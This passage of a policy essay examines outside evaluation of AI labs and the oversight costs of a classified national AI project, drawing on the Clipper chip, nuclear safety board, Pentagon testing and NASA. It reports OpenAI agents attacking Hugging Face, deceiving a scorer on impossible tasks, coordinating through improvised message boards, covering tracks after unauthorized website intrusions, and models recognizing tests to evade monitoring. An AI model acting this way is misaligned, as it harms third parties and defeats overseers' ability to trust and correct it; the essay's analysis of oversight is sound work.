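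This explanation improves on OpenAI's own account, in which the agents thought Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. A company that accepted OpenAI's account might respond by hiding the answers better, which would have helped little here because the agents already had them. Removing impossible tasks and training models not to deceive a scorer would help more. OpenAI's report drew partly on METR's work, so comparing the two reports probably understates METR's contribution.

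The investigation's main weakness was that AI did most of the reading. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model sometimes missed data and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied.

Goel and colleagues had found that models grade similar models leniently, which gave a reason to expect this. They needed only models that anyone can download for their research. A model from another developer might have assessed the transcripts more critically, but to use one, OpenAI would have had to send confidential records to a competitor or run a downloadable model on its own computers.

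METR also had a reason to be tactful, because it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. It admits that this worry affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

### Other findings by outsiders

In a separate exercise at OpenAI between July 21 and August 11, METR and Redwood did find faults before they had caused any known harm. Each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that they discovered several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs. Most of the faults were in OpenAI's internal software, so nobody could have found them by questioning a model.

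Some of the behavior behind the Hugging Face attack is not unique to OpenAI's agents. METR notes that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards, and cites an incident report by Britain's AI Security Institute on unsanctioned behavior during cyber tests. If several developers' agents behave this way, researchers who compare one company's models with another's might not see the behavior as abnormal.

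On October 1, the security firm Asymmetric Security reported that OpenAI's agents had covered their tracks after getting into government websites without permission, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

An evaluator that works with several companies can compare them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses together the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. But such an evaluator can also carry the same fault into several companies' tests. Irregular, the contractor whose test machines left Anthropic's models connected to the internet, also tested an OpenAI model, which broke into a real website whose name matched a fictional target. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular traced its customers' incidents to the same problem in one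 test scenario.

### Four levels of access

If a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, outside researchers who can use only the public version will probably get reassuring results, and the company's filters may hide how the model itself would have answered. Access to an unreleased model lets researchers warn of problems before release, but the model can still recognize the test. Even without deception, test results may not carry over to ordinary use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood says it is very hard to make them informative outside the settings tested.

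An evaluator with access to a model's internals can look for activity suggesting that the model has detected that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators now need this access.

Researchers with access to training records and staff can find out when the habit began and what encouraged it. METR had some of this access when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

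Tests on a finished model would almost certainly have missed the Hugging Face case. The agents began passing notes during training, and the model that led the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so outsiders could not have tested it. GPT-5.6 Sol did go on sale, and someone who gave the public version an impossible task might have found that it would cheat, but they would not have learned that hundreds of agents were cooperating inside OpenAI.

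Apollo Research suggests that an outside team could examine a company's training without publishing its secrets by reading the sensitive records and reporting only its conclusion. Apollo also argues that detecting scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, takes some skills that building models does not. An evaluator could bring together people with those skills and have them work across several developers. This would provide some of the pooling of expertise that supporters want from a merger, but Apollo thinks it will work only if such reviews become normal practice.

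Deeper access also creates more ways for secrets to leak. AI companies worry that evaluators could take what they learn to rivals. METR had two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers got no sensitive information. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Position* that evaluators have secrets too. If a developer sees the test questions in advance, it can train its model to pass.

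### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to in autumn 2026

On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR researchers had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish.

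News reports differ on what METR may see. Reuters says METR may not see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture (the design of the network). CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, a shorter version of the Reuters story, gives these as grounds for redacting what METR publishes, which would suggest that METR could read them. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's announcement in Spanish, supports the Reuters version. Anthropic's employees may talk to METR as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about those three subjects. The company also has a separate right to redact "narrow and predefined" categories.

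The limit on what evaluators may see of a model's architecture could matter for safety. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, the model would be harder to monitor, and an evaluator who could not see the design might not understand why.

Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier will get more information and be able to publish without approval, subject to redactions.

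OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Each gets access tailored to its assessment, from resources such as partly trained models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether the company's safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire, which analyzes models' internal activity, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

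Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Judging by the published terms, he seems right. A member of Anthropic's risk team can presumably investigate a suspicion across several models, whereas METR's first alignment assessment at OpenAI covers a single run.

The terms on redaction have varied from one review to the next:

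| Review | What the company may remove | What the evaluators may say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | Any nonpublic information, apart from the general scope and terms of the review | Whether anything important is missing, with details in wording agreed with OpenAI |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Sensitive information, from what was already only a broad public summary | Nothing about redactions without OpenAI's agreement |
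| METR at Anthropic | Information in narrow, predefined categories | Whether they think the redactions were justified, without revealing the contents |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | How the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |

Apollo writes that OpenAI "may request" redactions but doesn't say whether Apollo can refuse them. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that managers ignored a failed test. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo found no record of it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but could not repeat what the engineer said.

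### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company told AFP that they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures while doing work that included dealings with an external evaluator.

Korbak had been METR's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR but had given him no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations, and he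 denied leaking its intellectual property. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers said in their joint letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

OpenAI replied on October 9 that it had not fired anyone for raising safety concerns. In the statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described, but it did not explain what the breach was. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but OpenAI had published no evidence for them to judge.

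Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but the November agreement with METR is evidence against that. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could still make employees more cautious. An engineer who does not know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal may decide to tell evaluators as little as possible. Apollo's terms could add to employees' worry, because asking OpenAI to confirm an employee's account might reveal who gave it.

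### How much protection voluntary access gives

Supporters of a merger can argue that these arrangements are too weak to be worth preserving. The companies choose their evaluators and negotiate what the evaluators may examine. No law stops the companies from ending this access, and the White House accord is also voluntary.

The teams are also tiny. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. He expects METR's researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

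Some of the evaluators are also not financially independent. Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group, for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has called for embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR is better placed to refuse bad terms because it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

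There is too little evidence so far to show that outsiders catch most dangerous faults in time, as the earlier comparison of four developers with one project required. In the Hugging Face case, METR arrived after the damage was done. The review of OpenAI's monitoring found faults early, but it is only one example. METR's larger team at Anthropic and Apollo's team at OpenAI have had little time to produce more evidence.

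But competition has helped improve the terms. Altman promised embedded evaluators after Anthropic did, and comparing OpenAI's agreements with Anthropic's helped critics show that OpenAI's fell short. Evaluators negotiating with a merged project could not point to a better offer from a competitor.

A merged project could instead give its inspectors a legal right of access that managers could not withdraw, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for her board. But Congress could create the same right at separate companies, so the weakness of voluntary access is a stronger argument for a law than for a merger. Evaluators in a classified project might also need the government's permission to publish, which evaluators at private companies normally would not.

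## What classification would do to outside criticism

In a classified project, an evaluator who found a fault could discuss it only with people the government had cleared to hear about it. Private AI research is mostly free of such rules today, but much of a merged project's research could come under them without any new law.

### Which secrecy rules apply to AI now

Officials classify most government secrets under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009 and which a president can rewrite without Congress. It covers information whose release could damage national security, including scientific and technical information, but only if the government owns or controls it or someone produced it for the government. OpenAI's research for its own products therefore falls outside the order. The order would cover research in a state-owned project from the first day, and much of the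 work in a public-private partnership. If the government favored one private company, the order would mainly cover that company's work under government contracts.

The order forbids officials to classify basic research that is "not clearly related to the national security". A paper on why neural networks in general learn to recognize tests might be exempt, but a paper showing that the military's newest model does so almost certainly would not be. The order also forbids officials to classify a document to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment. But outsiders can't easily challenge the classification of a document they have never heard of, so enforcement depends mostly on people who already have access.

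The Atomic Energy Act is stricter than ordinary classification because it makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen who has never seen a government document. In 1979 the government used the Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the rule is constitutional. The Act affects AI only when a model, or a test of one, produces information about nuclear weapons, so Congress would have to pass a new law to treat AI research in general this way. Such a law would harm outside criticism more than ordinary classification would, because an academic who discovered a flaw independently could not publish it.

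Private companies already face restrictions other than classification. The government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, and in June the Commerce Department cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models.

A person who wants to see classified information needs a security clearance, a signed secrecy agreement and a "need to know", meaning that their job requires that particular information. Many people with access must also submit their later writing for government review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book because he had skipped this review, even though the government did not claim the book contained classified information. Unauthorized disclosure can bring up to ten years in prison under the Espionage Act, and up to life for someone who discloses nuclear secrets intending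 to harm the United States.

### Who would be shut out

Clearances normally go only to US citizens, so requiring them would exclude a large share of the people who now do AI research in the United States. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found that among the top researchers working at American institutions in 2022, 37 percent had earned their first degrees in the United States and 38 percent in China. The country of a first degree is only a rough guide to citizenship, and some of these researchers have since become Americans, so fewer than the 63 percent who studied abroad would be ineligible, but the loss would still be severe.

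Classification would make it harder for academics to publish, which they need to do to get jobs and doctorates, and some universities, including Stanford, do not allow classified research on campus. Nonprofit evaluators could get clearances only if a government agency sponsored them, so the government could keep out an evaluator it disliked without giving a public reason. In the AI Futures Project essay, Kokotajlo proposes letting at least ten thousand outside researchers use the models, which would be almost impossible if each of them needed a clearance.

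Journalists would have to rely on official statements or on sources who risked prison. Members of Congress do not need clearances, but committee chairs and agencies control who hears what. For the most sensitive programs, only a few leaders get briefings. Most members also lack cleared staff who could tell them whether a briefing on alignment made sense.

### Five experts and a secret cipher

Cleared experts and an outsider both examined parts of the same secret system in the case of the Clipper chip, a government encryption device that the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. The chip would encrypt telephone calls so that criminals and foreign spies could not listen, but police with legal authorization could. According to *Codes, Keys and Conflicts* (Landau, Kent and colleagues, 1994), the National Security Agency (NSA) designed both the system and its cipher, Skipjack.

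The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *EFFector Online Volume 5 No. 14* (1993) explained that the government could not publish the Skipjack cipher for review because it was classified. It was kept secret because anyone who knew the cipher could build telephones that used it without giving the police access to calls, and because foreign codebreakers could learn NSA techniques from it. Critics asked why they should trust a cipher they were not allowed to see.

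The administration responded by offering outside experts access to the details and letting them publicly report their findings. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited eleven people, who would need clearances, and six declined. The other five came from Georgetown University, three companies and Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the government. One of them was helping AT&T put the chip into a telephone.

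Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) met for three days in June and three in July to review the NSA's Skipjack cipher, and did some work in between. In *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, they admit that they did not have time for a full evaluation, which would have taken many years of labor. They concentrated on the NSA's own work designing the cipher and trying to break it. They also ran their own tests on an NSA supercomputer, with help from NSA staff. They concluded that there was "no significant risk" of anyone breaking Skipjack by a shortcut.

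Readers could check one of the panel's conclusions themselves, but they had to take its conclusion about shortcuts on trust. The one they could check was about trying every key. Skipjack's key was 80 bits long, 24 bits longer than the key of the standard cipher of the day, so this would take 2²⁴ times as many attempts. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24 halvings, or 36 years, for breaking Skipjack this way to cost as little as breaking the older cipher did in 1993.

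The NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998, and academics immediately began attacking it. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) describes an attack faster than trying every key, but it works only on a version with 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds of scrambling. The panel had been right about the full cipher, though perhaps by a narrower margin than its wording suggested.

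### The flaw in the other half of the system

The flaw was in the part that let the police in. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit block of data called the law enforcement access field. It contained:

- the chip's serial number (32 bits);
- a copy of the key for that call, locked with the chip's own secret key (80 bits);
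- a checksum, a short number that let the receiving chip test whether the field was valid (16 bits).

Police would use the serial number to get the two halves of the chip's key, unlock the key for the call, and listen. To stop people from leaving out the field, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid one. But the chip did not have the sender's secret key, so it could test only the checksum and could not verify that the locked copy of the call's key was genuine.

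Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, realized this test was too easy to pass. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 values, so about one in 65,536 random fields would pass by luck. Someone who wanted to avoid a wiretap could feed random fields into their own device until it accepted one, then send that. The receiving chip would accept it too, and the conversation would have Skipjack's full protection. Police who opened the field would find random digits where the key should have been.

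Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, tried this on a plug-in computer card that used the same system. Each attempt took 38 milliseconds, so a forgery took about 42 minutes on average. This was too slow for telephone calls but practical for email and stored files, and 60 cards together could do it in under 45 seconds. Two people who both wanted to evade the police did not need a forgery, because the receiving card could be made to accept a field it had generated itself.

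A 32-bit checksum would have raised the average time for the attack on one card from 42 minutes to about five years. But the field had no room for the extra bits, so adding them would have meant redesigning the chips or giving up part of the encrypted key. The government could have acted on outside criticism more easily before it settled the design.

The flaw defeated the government's access, which was the reason for building the system, but it did not expose anyone's conversations to eavesdroppers. NIST replied in its June 1994 *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that government researchers had "recognized and accepted" that a determined user could get around the access feature. It gave no record of when they recognized this. If they knew from the start, the system's designers had not missed the flaw, but the public had been debating the chip without knowing about it.

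### What the panel had not been asked

The president had asked Brickell and four other cleared experts to assess the cipher. They chose to look further because a good cipher is no use in a bad system, and NSA staff briefed them on the access field. But the government was still designing the arrangements for holding keys, so they left everything except the cipher for a later report. It would therefore be unfair to say they approved the access field, which was the part that failed. Two of the five, Stephen Kent and David Maher, later commented on Blaze's paper before he published it.

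A panel reviewing a secret AI project could end up in the same position. Its members might correctly confirm that a model had passed every safety test, but not have been asked whether the model could recognize the tests. The public would hear that independent experts had approved the model.

Blaze did not need classified information, but he did need some help from the NSA. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), he recalls that he and a colleague posted a factual summary of an NSA briefing online, and that the agency then invited him to visit, lent him the card and agreed that he could publish what he learned. Blaze credits Ken Shirriff, who had less access, with pointing out earlier, in an online forum in January 1994, that the checksum might be open to this kind of guessing.

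One case can show that an accurate review by cleared experts may leave a serious flaw unreported and that an outsider can find it, but not how often this happens. The known cases are a poor sample because the public usually doesn't hear about faults that cleared reviewers catch or faults that nobody catches. It's also unclear whether Blaze's discovery caused the chip to fail. He thinks the scheme would have failed anyway, because it required expensive hardware when software could encrypt cheaply, and because a store of everyone's keys would have attracted thieves.

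Conditions were also unusually good for an outsider. The government wanted the public to buy the chip, so it had to let devices out of its control. Anyone with a card could repeat Blaze's experiment in about an hour. A secret AI project might release nothing comparable.

### What cleared experts can offer

Supporters of a national project could reply by calling for better cleared reviewers, with a wider remit and more time. Congress arranged something like this in November 1993, when it ordered an independent study of encryption policy and told the NSA to cooperate. Thirteen of the 16 members of the study committee had clearances, including a former deputy director of the NSA. Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of modern public cryptography, also served on the committee.

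The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that the cleared members thought the policy debate could take place without classified material. They found that the secret details mattered in particular operations but were not essential to the main arguments. This was valuable because uncleared critics could not have established it. Officials can always tell such critics that they would change their minds if they knew the secrets, but the 13 cleared members had seen them and disagreed. However, the report came out three years after the government announced the chip, and an AI project could train several generations of models in that time.

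JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with security clearances, has advised the US government since 1960. In 1995 it studied whether the country could rely on its nuclear weapons without further test explosions. JASON concluded that it could, and the government published a summary of the group's reasons without revealing how the weapons worked. Days later, President Clinton backed a complete test ban. A similar group could examine an AI project's safety case and publish its main reasoning.

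But JASON's sponsors pay for its studies and largely control whether the public sees them. The National Research Council lists an August 1993 JASON study of encryption that was still unpublished in 1996. In 2019 the Defense Department ended its contract with the group, which survived because the agency that runs the nuclear weapons program took over as sponsor.

The pool of cleared experts is also small. Kent and another Skipjack panel member, Dorothy Denning, both served on the group that produced *Codes, Keys and Conflicts*. Hellman had suggested tests to the Skipjack panel before he joined the National Research Council's committee. These experts were capable and often disagreed, but when a government keeps consulting the same few people, any assumption they share is likely to survive several reviews.

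Congressional committees can hold closed hearings, demand documents and cut a project's budget, none of which JASON can do. They would need their own technical advisers to know which documents to demand.

### Which parts of a safety case could be public

Some secrets about AI deserve protection. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without its safeguards, and no one could take the copy back. A safety test can also stop working once its questions are public, because later models may learn the answers from their training data. A good cipher doesn't depend on secrecy about its design in this way. Brickell and colleagues found that the cipher Skipjack would be just as strong if everyone knew how it worked.

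A safety case for a secret model could still separate its argument from its most sensitive evidence:

| Part of the case | Could be public | For cleared reviewers only |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The uses and dangers it covers | Details of secret military uses |
| Tests | What each test is meant to detect, the pass mark and the score | Exact questions, and answers that would help someone build a weapon |
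| Training | The general method, and known ways it can go wrong | Code, data and techniques that would help a rival |
| Security and monitoring | What kinds of attack or misbehavior the safeguards should stop | Network layouts, unrepaired weaknesses and the model's weights |
| Disagreements | The substance of objections that remain unresolved | Details that would expose a secret or an anonymous critic |

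Outsiders could make some useful criticisms from the public parts. They could notice that a test assumed the model was not pretending, or that two safeguards depended on the same contractor, much as the published outline of the access field was enough to raise doubts about its checksum. But they could not tell whether the project had reported its scores honestly or left out a failed test. Cleared reviewers would have to check that, and they would need the right to say publicly if the summary was misleading.

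### State secrets and trade secrets

Supporters of a merger point out that companies keep secrets too. Classification differs from company secrecy mainly in what happens when someone wants to reveal a fault.

A former employee who breaks a company's secrecy agreement risks a lawsuit and perhaps a great deal of money. Stealing trade secrets can also be a crime, but federal law protects people who disclose them in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. Within days, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were able to publicly dispute OpenAI's reasons for firing them. In a classified project, they might have had to submit their posts for review by the government they were criticizing. They could have taken their complaints to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, but not to the public.

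An employer can also decide to tolerate criticism. Some AT&T executives could not understand why Blaze would publish flaws in a system their company was selling, but managers at Bell Laboratories defended him. A sympathetic manager in a classified project would not have the authority to let a researcher publish secrets.

Courts can force companies to disclose facts. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, for instance, put years of its founders' private emails on the public record. The government can resist disclosure more easily by claiming secrecy. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians who died in the crash of a military plane asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it after officials said it concerned secret equipment. When the report became public about half a century later, it described poor maintenance and contained almost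 nothing about the equipment.

State secrecy has some advantages for outsiders. Federal agencies have to keep records, and most classified documents become eligible for automatic release after 25 years, whereas a company may never release its records. A president can also declassify a document immediately. These rules would help historians more than people trying to stop a dangerous training run.

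Congress could reduce the damage by writing an exemption into the law that created the project. The law might forbid officials to classify safety test results, except for specific details such as weapon recipes, and let cleared evaluators appeal to a court when the project blocked a finding. Judges usually defer to officials on national security, so the law would have to require them to examine the evidence themselves.

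## How independent oversight bodies have fared inside government technology programs

A law can give reviewers every right they need and still fail if officials ignore it. Congress and federal agencies have several times put independent reviewers inside dangerous or secret government programs, and four of these bodies have existed long enough to judge:

- The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), which Congress created in 1988, reviews safety at the sites where the Energy Department makes and maintains nuclear weapons.
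- The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a post dating from 1983, judges for the Pentagon whether new weapons work in realistic combat conditions.
- NASA's technical authorities are engineers, safety officials and doctors who gained the power to challenge program managers after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003.
- The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency since 2007, reviews counterterrorism programs, including secret ones.

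| Body | Who appoints and can dismiss | What it may see | Power to stop work | Public findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety board | The president appoints five members with Senate approval; courts have not settled whether Congress can protect them from dismissal | Any site, person or record the board considers necessary | None | Recommendations and the energy secretary's answers |
| Pentagon test director | The president appoints with Senate approval, and can dismiss but must tell Congress why | Any Defense Department record the director considers necessary | Must approve test plans; full production has to wait for the director's report | Annual report, without its classified parts |
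| NASA technical authorities | NASA's leaders appoint and can reassign them | Nearly everything the program has | Can withhold approval, but the administrator can overrule them | Few, though NASA's engineering center publishes many studies |
| Privacy board | The president appoints five members with Senate approval; the law sets no limit on dismissal | Relevant records of any agency, including classified ones | None | Reports, without their classified parts |

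### The nuclear board and the duty to answer

For most of the Cold War, the Energy Department and its predecessors judged the safety of their own weapons plants while under pressure to produce more weapons. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to check the plants from outside the department. According to the Government Accountability Office's review *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), the board has about 110 staff to cover roughly 100 facilities at ten sites, and it keeps inspectors permanently at five of those sites.

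The board can't fine anyone or close a plant, so its main tool is the formal recommendation. Under the U.S. Code (2023), it must send the energy secretary a draft at least 30 days before issuing a recommendation, then publish the final version. The secretary has 45 days to answer in writing, or up to 90 if the board agrees. The secretary may reject the recommendation but must publish the answer, so Congress and people who live near the plant can read it.

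In October 1995, the board made a recommendation that changed how the whole department works. The department's sites had managed safety through a patchwork of separate rules, and the board wanted a single system for every hazardous job. Before starting, staff would define the work, identify what could go wrong and choose precautions. They would then follow those precautions and use what they learned to plan the next job. The department accepted the idea within a few months and wrote it into its contracts, requiring the companies that run the sites to follow it.

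Energy secretaries have also rejected recommendations from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. One, from 2019, concerned the tritium plants at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where an earthquake could start a fire that exposed nearby workers to radiation. The board pursued the issue by requiring a yearly progress report. By July 2026, it had not received the report due that April.

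In May 2018 the Department of Energy issued an order on how its staff should deal with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Defense Daily's *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites* reported that the order sharply limited the board's access to contractors. The department also claimed the right to decide which information the board needed, and to withhold drafts and internal discussions. Congress responded in the defense act for fiscal year 2020 by narrowing the grounds on which the secretary could refuse access and confirming that the board could see internal discussions if it kept them confidential. The department then replaced its order.

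Six years later, the Department of Energy returned to the same positions. In a memo of March 10, 2026, two senior officials told site managers not to give the board draft safety standards. If a board request seemed to exceed the board's authority, managers were to send it to headquarters and the department's lawyers. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) objected in April that the memo contradicted the amended law. For example, the officials wrote that the safety of atomic weapons was outside the board's functions, but they left out the next sentence of the statute, which gives the board access to any information about those weapons that it needs for its other work.

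The department has some grounds for its position. It is legally responsible for the sites, the board only advises, and officials may speak less freely in front of an outsider. But an official who decides what is relevant to an inspection can keep the inspectors away from the worst problem.

In July the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that its access problems were "the most significant in its history". The Department of Energy had explicitly denied eight requests in six months, some for meetings and reports that the board's staff had been given access to for years. The board could not finish a review of electrical testers at the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and take apart nuclear weapons. A faulty tester could send stray current into a nuclear explosive. Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that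 the board still lacked full access to the Nevada test site in late November.

The public has also lost access to weekly reports by inspectors at the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* reported that the board had stopped posting them while it worked with the Department of Energy on a review of sensitive information.

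### A board with one member

The board was poorly placed to resist. It had weakened itself in the late 2010s, when outside assessments blamed feuding members for low morale and declining influence. The Center for Public Integrity, a news organization, reported in 2017 that the board's chairman, Sean Sullivan, had privately asked the White House to abolish it. GAO found that the board had since acted on 36 of 41 recommendations for improving its management. One it had not fully met was to find new members, whom only the president and Senate can appoint.

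The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board needs three members for a quorum. It lost its quorum in October 2023, under President Biden, according to the board's *Press Releases*, and again in January 2025. Patricia Lee has been the only member since October 2025, and her term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). Congress contributed to the problem when the same act that strengthened the board's access also stopped most members from staying on after their terms until a successor arrived.

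Shetty (2025), in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, described a board still working at limited capacity, including on a plutonium plant at Los Alamos. But after a year without a quorum, the board can no longer make formal recommendations, and The Spokesman-Review quoted GAO's warning that it could then offer "only nonbinding advice". Its formal recommendations were never binding either, but the board has lost the power to make the secretary answer them.

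By July 2026 Trump had announced no nominees, although the White House had asked Congress for $45 million to run the agency, $3 million more than the year before. The staff can therefore keep inspecting, but they have much less power to make anyone respond.

### The Pentagon's tester and the F-35

Unlike the nuclear board, the Pentagon's test director has a role in the buying process. The military cannot begin operational tests of a major weapon until the director has approved the test plan. After the tests, the director must tell the defense secretary and Congress whether the weapon works before full production can begin, but the secretary can still buy a weapon that failed.

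The office had an early success. In 1985 its first director, John Krings, reported that the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had not adequately protected troops in simulated combat. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled the gun that August, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion on it.

The office found the F-35 fighter program harder to influence. Its yearly reports described the jet's faults in detail for more than a decade. In its report for 2019, the office counted 873 unresolved deficiencies and called the accuracy of the gun in the Air Force's version unacceptable. Final operational tests began in December 2018 and did not finish until September 2023, partly because a simulator was late. The Pentagon approved full production in March 2024. By then, the manufacturer had delivered nearly 1,000 jets under "low-rate" contracts, which in some years covered more than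 140 aircraft.

The legal barrier stayed in place throughout, but the program grew through activities that came before the point where the barrier applied. The same could happen in an AI project if its board had to approve each "deployment" but not the internal use of research prototypes like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the test office from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. Congress had not reduced the office's duties, so about half as many people had to approve the plans, watch the tests and write the reports. They would have to either delay programs or examine them less closely.

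### NASA before and after Columbia

NASA's safety staff worked alongside the space shuttle program and could see almost everything it did, which is more than most outside evaluators can see of an AI company. Their access did not prevent the loss of the shuttle Columbia. During its launch on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing. Engineers wanted pictures of the damage, but managers turned down their requests. On February 1 the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

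The Columbia Accident Investigation Board published its report in August 2003. NASA's administrator had appointed the board, then loosened the agency's control over it after members of Congress complained that NASA was choosing its own investigators. The board found that safety staff depended on the shuttle program for much of their funding. In meetings about the foam strike, they had accepted the managers' analysis when they should have questioned it. Worried engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, although managers would normally have had to prove that it was safe.

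After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, investigators called for an independent safety office, and NASA created one at its headquarters. But investigators of the later Columbia disaster found that headquarters did not directly control the safety staff who worked on the shuttle, so those staff still depended on the shuttle program.

The investigators recommended a separate technical authority to set requirements and approve every exception to them. Headquarters would pay for it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. After revising the design, NASA gave this role to engineers, safety officials and doctors outside each program's chain of command, who can take their objections to a decision as far as the administrator. In 2003 NASA also set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center in Virginia, which draws specialists from across the agency and does its own tests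 and analyses. Both program managers and engineers who disagree with them can ask the center for help.

The new arrangement was tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded a "no-go" for a shuttle flight because foam might again come off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He reasoned that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station, so he was risking the vehicle and not their lives. Scolese and O'Connor accepted this and did not appeal. The public knew who had objected and why, and Griffin had to take personal responsibility for the decision. The shuttle launched on July 4 and returned safely.

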